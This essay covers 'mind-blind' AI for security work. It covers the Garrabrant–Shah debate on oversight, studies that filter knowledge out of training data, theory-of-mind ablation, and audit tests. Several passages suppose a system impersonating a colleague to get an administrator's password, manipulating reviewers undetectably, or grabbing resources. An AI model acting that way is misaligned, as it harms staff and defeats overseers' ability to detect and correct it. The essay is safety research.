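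Information about how people behave is harder to remove from logs. Suppose an administrator approves almost every access request within a minute on Friday afternoons, but takes an hour on Mondays. A system with the logs could predict when a false request would be approved, even without being given a theory of psychology. A plan of the network's connections and permissions would reveal much less about the administrator, but it would omit any undocumented connections.

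Email is the most dangerous input because a system could use an administrator's messages to work out which colleague it should impersonate to get the administrator's password, and what that colleague would say.

A system can learn more about an owner from even bare weights if she keeps revising them. If it kept 100 of its own reports and the changes she made after each, it might learn what kind of report makes her raise a weight. Deleting the record between rounds would prevent this, but a weaker form of the problem would remain. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that when people reject bad outputs and repair the system, they tend to end up with a version whose remaining mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying than a system that fits its outputs to a model of its reviewers, because the selection is weaker and less frequent.

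### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In a recorded 2021 conversation, Garrabrant told Shah that his main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He now worried less that a system that models people would suddenly start manipulating them, and more that its overseers couldn't tell whether it was doing so. He thought people might learn, with 20 years of hard work, to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate thoughts about humans from manipulative ones. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder the closer a task is to manipulation.

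This gives a practical reason to keep email out of a security system. If the system has only weights and a network plan, an overseer who finds it thinking about the staff would have a clear warning. The overseer would learn very little from the same finding if email gave the system a legitimate reason to think about them.

Shah's main claim was that the amount of human modelling depends mostly on the task, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. He qualified this during the conversation, accepting that feedback on a system's results can be nearly free of information about people, but feedback on how it reached them probably can't. For physics, he guessed that judging the reasoning as well might multiply the human information by ten, though he admitted he had made that number up. For sales or marketing it would make almost no difference, because those tasks already involve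 a lot of information about people.

The search for attacks is more like physics. A program that looks for useful bit flips can learn solely from a test of whether each flip worked. If engineers instead scored its reports for how convincing they were, the program would learn what convinces engineers.

Garrabrant admitted that a system that doesn't learn its reasoning from people may reason in ways they can't follow. Shah thought the approach might be safer for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but he was much more afraid of it for far more capable ones. Such a system might seek more resources and very quickly learn about people to get them. This worry is greater for a security system than for one that folds proteins, because a system that can break into computers can reach human writing that nobody gave it.

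They also discussed whether thinking about agents in general is dangerous. Garrabrant found it less frightening than thinking about humans, but Shah would probably exclude it too. Worst-case allocation only just avoids the problem, because its solver represents attacks but not what an attacker wants. A solver for security games also represents what the attacker wants.

Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expected the approach to succeed. Garrabrant wanted people to study it because he was dissatisfied with every alternative, while Shah would not have put resources into it.

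### Which current tools are mind-blind

Many existing tools have no model of minds, except for the trace of one in any test of whether an attack succeeded. Revizor compares measurements of a processor, ExploreFault learns by trial and error on a simulated cipher, and the program for power grids solves an optimisation problem. People used their knowledge to design these tools, for instance when they listed which system calls are sensitive, but the tools can't use that knowledge to predict what a person will do.

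Language models such as Claude Mythos Preview are different, because what they learned about people from human writing may help them find flaws. A comment such as "fix this properly later" suggests that the programmer settled for a makeshift fix. A function's name shows what its author meant it to do, which helps find flaws like the payroll program's, where the code breaks no general rule. But such a model might find as many flaws without knowing anything about people. Testing this would require training a comparable model that lacked this knowledge.

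Source code is human writing, but developers could remove the comments and rename every variable before training, and some searches would still work almost as well. VIPER, for example, didn't need the name of OpenSSH's "authenticated" variable to find it.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual environments generated by a program, instead of on human text and video. Researchers have since trained language models on program-generated data, though mostly to prepare them for training on ordinary text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a model that first learns to predict patterns on a grid of cells that a small neural network repeatedly updates. This prepared the model for language better than an initial round of web text did. The model then trained on ordinary writing, so the finished system was not mind-blind. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026)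 also tests abstract data as a complement to normal training data, and reports that it can teach skills that normal data doesn't.

### Removing a subject from the training data

A developer who needs human text could try to remove the parts about people. Recent experiments show that removing a narrow subject can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from a body of text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model that judged whether each was really about the subject. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

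The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of this knowledge, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, but they still lacked much of the unfiltered model's knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, have generally not withstood more than a few dozen steps of such training.

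Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove models' medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of biology by filtering single tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the training data. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

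### Whether filtering would work for people

A brief search found no study that tried to remove knowledge of people from a model's training data. Removing this knowledge would be much harder than removing knowledge of medicine, because nearly all writing mentions people. For example, a physics textbook explains what Newton believed, and a bug report describes what users expect. A list of forbidden terms that included "want", "think" and "hope" would flag most documents in any collection.

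A model may learn about people from stray remarks alone. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter meant to remove text about people would have to catch remarks far more common than those phrases.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. The ability to predict people is not a tendency, but it probably doesn't depend on a small set of documents either. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) leaves the question of which training text strengthens this ability to a future experiment, so a developer wouldn't know what to remove first.

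Another approach is to damage a model's *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe or want, after training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for this ability. A typical test describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label without looking inside, and the model is asked what Sam thinks the bag contains.

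The team excluded parameters that were also important for language in general, then overwrote the rest with average values. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters significantly lowered its theory-of-mind scores. But most of the models also did worse on a general knowledge exam and at copying out a passage. The parameters affected how a model tracks word positions, so the team had damaged something much more general than a model of minds. They found no such set of parameters in models that track position differently, and one of those models improved on the tests.

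### What an auditor could check

An auditor can start with the system's inputs. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with a subject filtered out of their training data answered questions about it well when given the relevant passage. A system trained without any knowledge of people might likewise learn a lot about them from a folder of staff email. The auditor would therefore need a record of everything the system received, including what it found while searching a network.

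The training data is easy to check if a program generated all of it. If it includes human text, the auditor can take a sample of the filtered data and count the passages about people that the filter missed, but can't tell from that count how much the model learned from them.

The remaining option is to test what the system can predict. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes why the usual theory-of-mind tests are a poor guide. A model may have memorised the published questions, so one researcher had an assistant write 40 new ones. Another researcher changed a question about Sam and a bag of popcorn by making the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and models often gave the wrong answer. Many of these errors disappeared when the question explained what being transparent implied. A system can therefore fail the test because it doesn't understand that people can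 see what is inside a transparent bag.

Low scores can also reflect poor prompts. *PICTURE* (2026) presents a prompt that improves a model's answers by telling it to write down what each character doesn't know. An auditor who tested a system without such a prompt could underestimate it. The auditor also shouldn't rely on how a model talks about minds. Developers often train models not to claim feelings, and *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that such claims can be separated from the ability to reason about other minds.

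A security system may not be able to read stories, so its auditor would need tests in a form it can process. The auditor could give it two records from the same network, such as a server's temperature and the times when an employee logs in. The system should be able to predict the temperature. If it also predicts the logins much better than a simple average would, it has learned something about the employee.

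The auditor also has to check that the system can't pass or fail by a trick. The original version of O'Brien and colleagues' test had four options per question, and always choosing the longest one scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

As a tougher test, the auditor can train a copy of the system on data about people and measure how quickly it improves. If it catches up within a few dozen steps, it probably already had the ability. Slow progress would be better evidence that the ability was missing, especially if a system that had never processed human data learned at the same rate.

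None of these tests can prove that the ability is absent. A system that gets 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right could still have a true accuracy of nearly 60%. With 10,000 questions the uncertainty falls to about one percentage point, but only for the kinds of prediction the auditor thought to test.
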